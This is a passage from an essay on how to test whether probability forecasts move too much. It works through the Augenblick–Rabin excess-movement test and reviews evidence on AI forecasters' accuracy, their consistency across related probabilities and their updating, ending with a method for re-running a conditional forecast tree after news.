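In the running example, the forecast has a 20% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5. The average squared movement is 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0025. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.0475 to 0.045.

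Now suppose someone's forecast goes from 20% to 35%, then 30%, then 60%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| 35% to 30% | 0.0025 | 0.0175 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |
| Total | 0.1150 | −0.0800 |

Movement is 0.115, but uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so there is an excess of 0.195. This doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted, because a perfectly rational forecaster can also produce an excess. If such a forecaster starts at 20% and learns the answer in one step, the forecast drops to zero four times out of five. Movement is then 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.16, which leaves a deficit of 0.12. One time in five, the forecast jumps to 100%, with movement of 0.64 and the same fall in uncertainty, which leaves an excess of 0.48. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to zero.

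A single series of forecasts has to move a lot before it counts as evidence of too much movement. By a formula in the 2019 draft of Augenblick and Rabin's article, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2 by the time the question resolves. The series above has a total movement of 0.115. Too little movement is even harder to establish from one series, because a rational forecast can move very little. If a danger could appear on any day but doesn't, a rational forecast falls towards zero in tiny steps, which add up to hardly any movement.

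Across many questions, the lucky and unlucky series should cancel. If 100 unrelated questions have an average excess of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02 and the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero. A rational forecaster would have an average at least that high about one time in 160. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, since the release of one good model can change the forecasts on dozens of them. A forecaster should therefore count such a group as closer to one question than to dozens.

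Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. About 19 resolved questions that started at 20% should produce that much movement. The update in the running example contributes 0.0025 on average, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such updates. The test is therefore of little use for evaluating a forecast of catastrophe, but applying it to the same person's forecasts of nearer events can provide some evidence about the forecaster.

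The draft compares how much forecasts moved with how much uncertainty fell, using more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others.

Excess movement doesn't always mean overreaction, because the test detects a tendency for forecasts to drift back towards 50%, and a forecaster who starts far too low will show it. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by July 2025. Going from there to 100% means movement of 0.95 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.02, but the mistake was in the initial forecast rather than the jump. A forecaster can distinguish the two cases by also checking the direction of the changes. Overreaction produces rises followed by falls, while a forecast that started too low mostly rises.

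This test can't be applied to a series of median dates, like the AI Futures Project's, because a two-year shift is a bigger change for someone with a narrow range than for someone with a wide one. It is better to log the probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date. Checking only the average forecast can also miss errors elsewhere in the range, as *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows with a worked example.

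### How good AI forecasters are

Keeping a tree current is tedious, even with only four indicators and their 16 combinations. An AI system can redo the forecasts for every combination within hours of a news event, and by late 2026 the best systems forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on short-term questions.

AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was first and people were second and third. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus' separate comparison of teams. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.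 Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 more than nine times in ten, so the result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

This doesn't carry over very far to updating a tree. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions about events in the following few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. It also picked the ten bots by their final places among 173, which favours lucky ones. Metaculus tells bot makers that these tournaments don't require a bot to revise its forecasts.

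Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, has criticised how such comparisons are reported. FRI's blog summary of a LEAP survey called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting, because their median date for AI beating the superforecaster score on ForecastBench was 2028, two years before the experts'. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the summary left out a qualification in the full report. Many panellists thought the milestone would mean less than it seemed, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions reward looking up data, and repeated attempts by many AI systems make a lucky pass likely. The complaint is fair, since someone can expect AI to pass a test soon precisely because they think the test is easy.

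The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts came from people working largely alone in July 2024, with minimal updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. FRI had already warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable with age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, and its remark that Metaculus' professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer fits the 2026 results. But its point about updating still holds and is the most important one for conditional trees.

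Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems are forecasting or copying. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. There is some evidence that AI systems can do more than copy. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) was less accurate than busy markets, but averaging its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone, so it must have added some information. Most branches of a catastrophe tree have no market, or only a thin one, so a system that relies on prices would lose its main source of information there.

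### Whether their branches fit together

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates follow the law of total probability. Each model read records, such as a fault-inspection log. In separate conversations, it then estimated the overall probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible explanation, and the probability of the outcome under each explanation. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the overall probability differed from the weighted average of the probabilities under each explanation by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models did considerably worse, and longer reasoning didn't help.

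The gap was a useful warning sign. In every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, partly because two numbers that disagree can't both be right. However, Potash built the problems so that the key probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so they provide little evidence about a branch with a 0.1% probability.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for sets of related probabilities on real forecasting questions. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets broke the rule being tested for nearly every pairing of model and basic probability rule. When one conversation covered the whole set, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. A whole tree should therefore go into one conversation, although a model that can see its earlier answers may just be making the later ones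 fit.

When related forecasts contradict each other, it is better to reconsider the reasoning behind them than to adjust the numbers until they add up. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and reconcile them. This cut inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers arithmetically removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. The method covers opposites, exhaustive lists of outcomes and events that include one another. It does not yet cover conditional forecasts, but the lesson seems likely to apply to them and to human forecasters too.

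The evidence on updating is more mixed. Filbry and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode applied Bayes' rule badly. Reasoning models computed nearly exact answers when given all the necessary probabilities, and one that could run code handled problems with no neat formula. Estimating those probabilities is usually harder for a forecaster than computing with them.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined how models' beliefs change as they reason about a question. A rational forecaster's starting belief shouldn't predict which way the belief will move. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the models' starting beliefs did predict the direction. High beliefs tended to rise and low ones to fall, so reasoning reinforced the models' first opinions. The effect was smallest on forecasting questions. The study used older models and tested reasoning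 rather than reactions to outside news, so it gives a reason to check current systems for this bias but doesn't establish that they have it.

### Re-running the tree after news

These results suggest running the whole tree twice with the same model, once with only the information available before the news and once with the news included, and using the difference on each branch. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, reporting 60% when 85% would be right, and the same bias would exaggerate a small risk of catastrophe. Comparing two runs should remove some of it. They also found that individual runs were unstable, so each version needs an average of several runs. The prompt shouldn't include the forecaster's own revised numbers, since the model may copy them, as GPT-4.5 seems to have copied market prices.

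Doing the same with irrelevant news now and then is a useful check. If a story about a football transfer changes the estimated risk of catastrophe by half a point, a half-point change after a relevant event can't be distinguished from noise.

The forecaster should then find the branch where the model's update differs most from their own and read the reasons for both. The difference will sometimes come from a report the forecaster missed and sometimes from the model misreading the resolution criteria. The forecaster should log both updates. After a year or two, enough indicators will have resolved to show whose revisions were better on near-term questions, and the forecaster can decide how much weight to give the model's next update.
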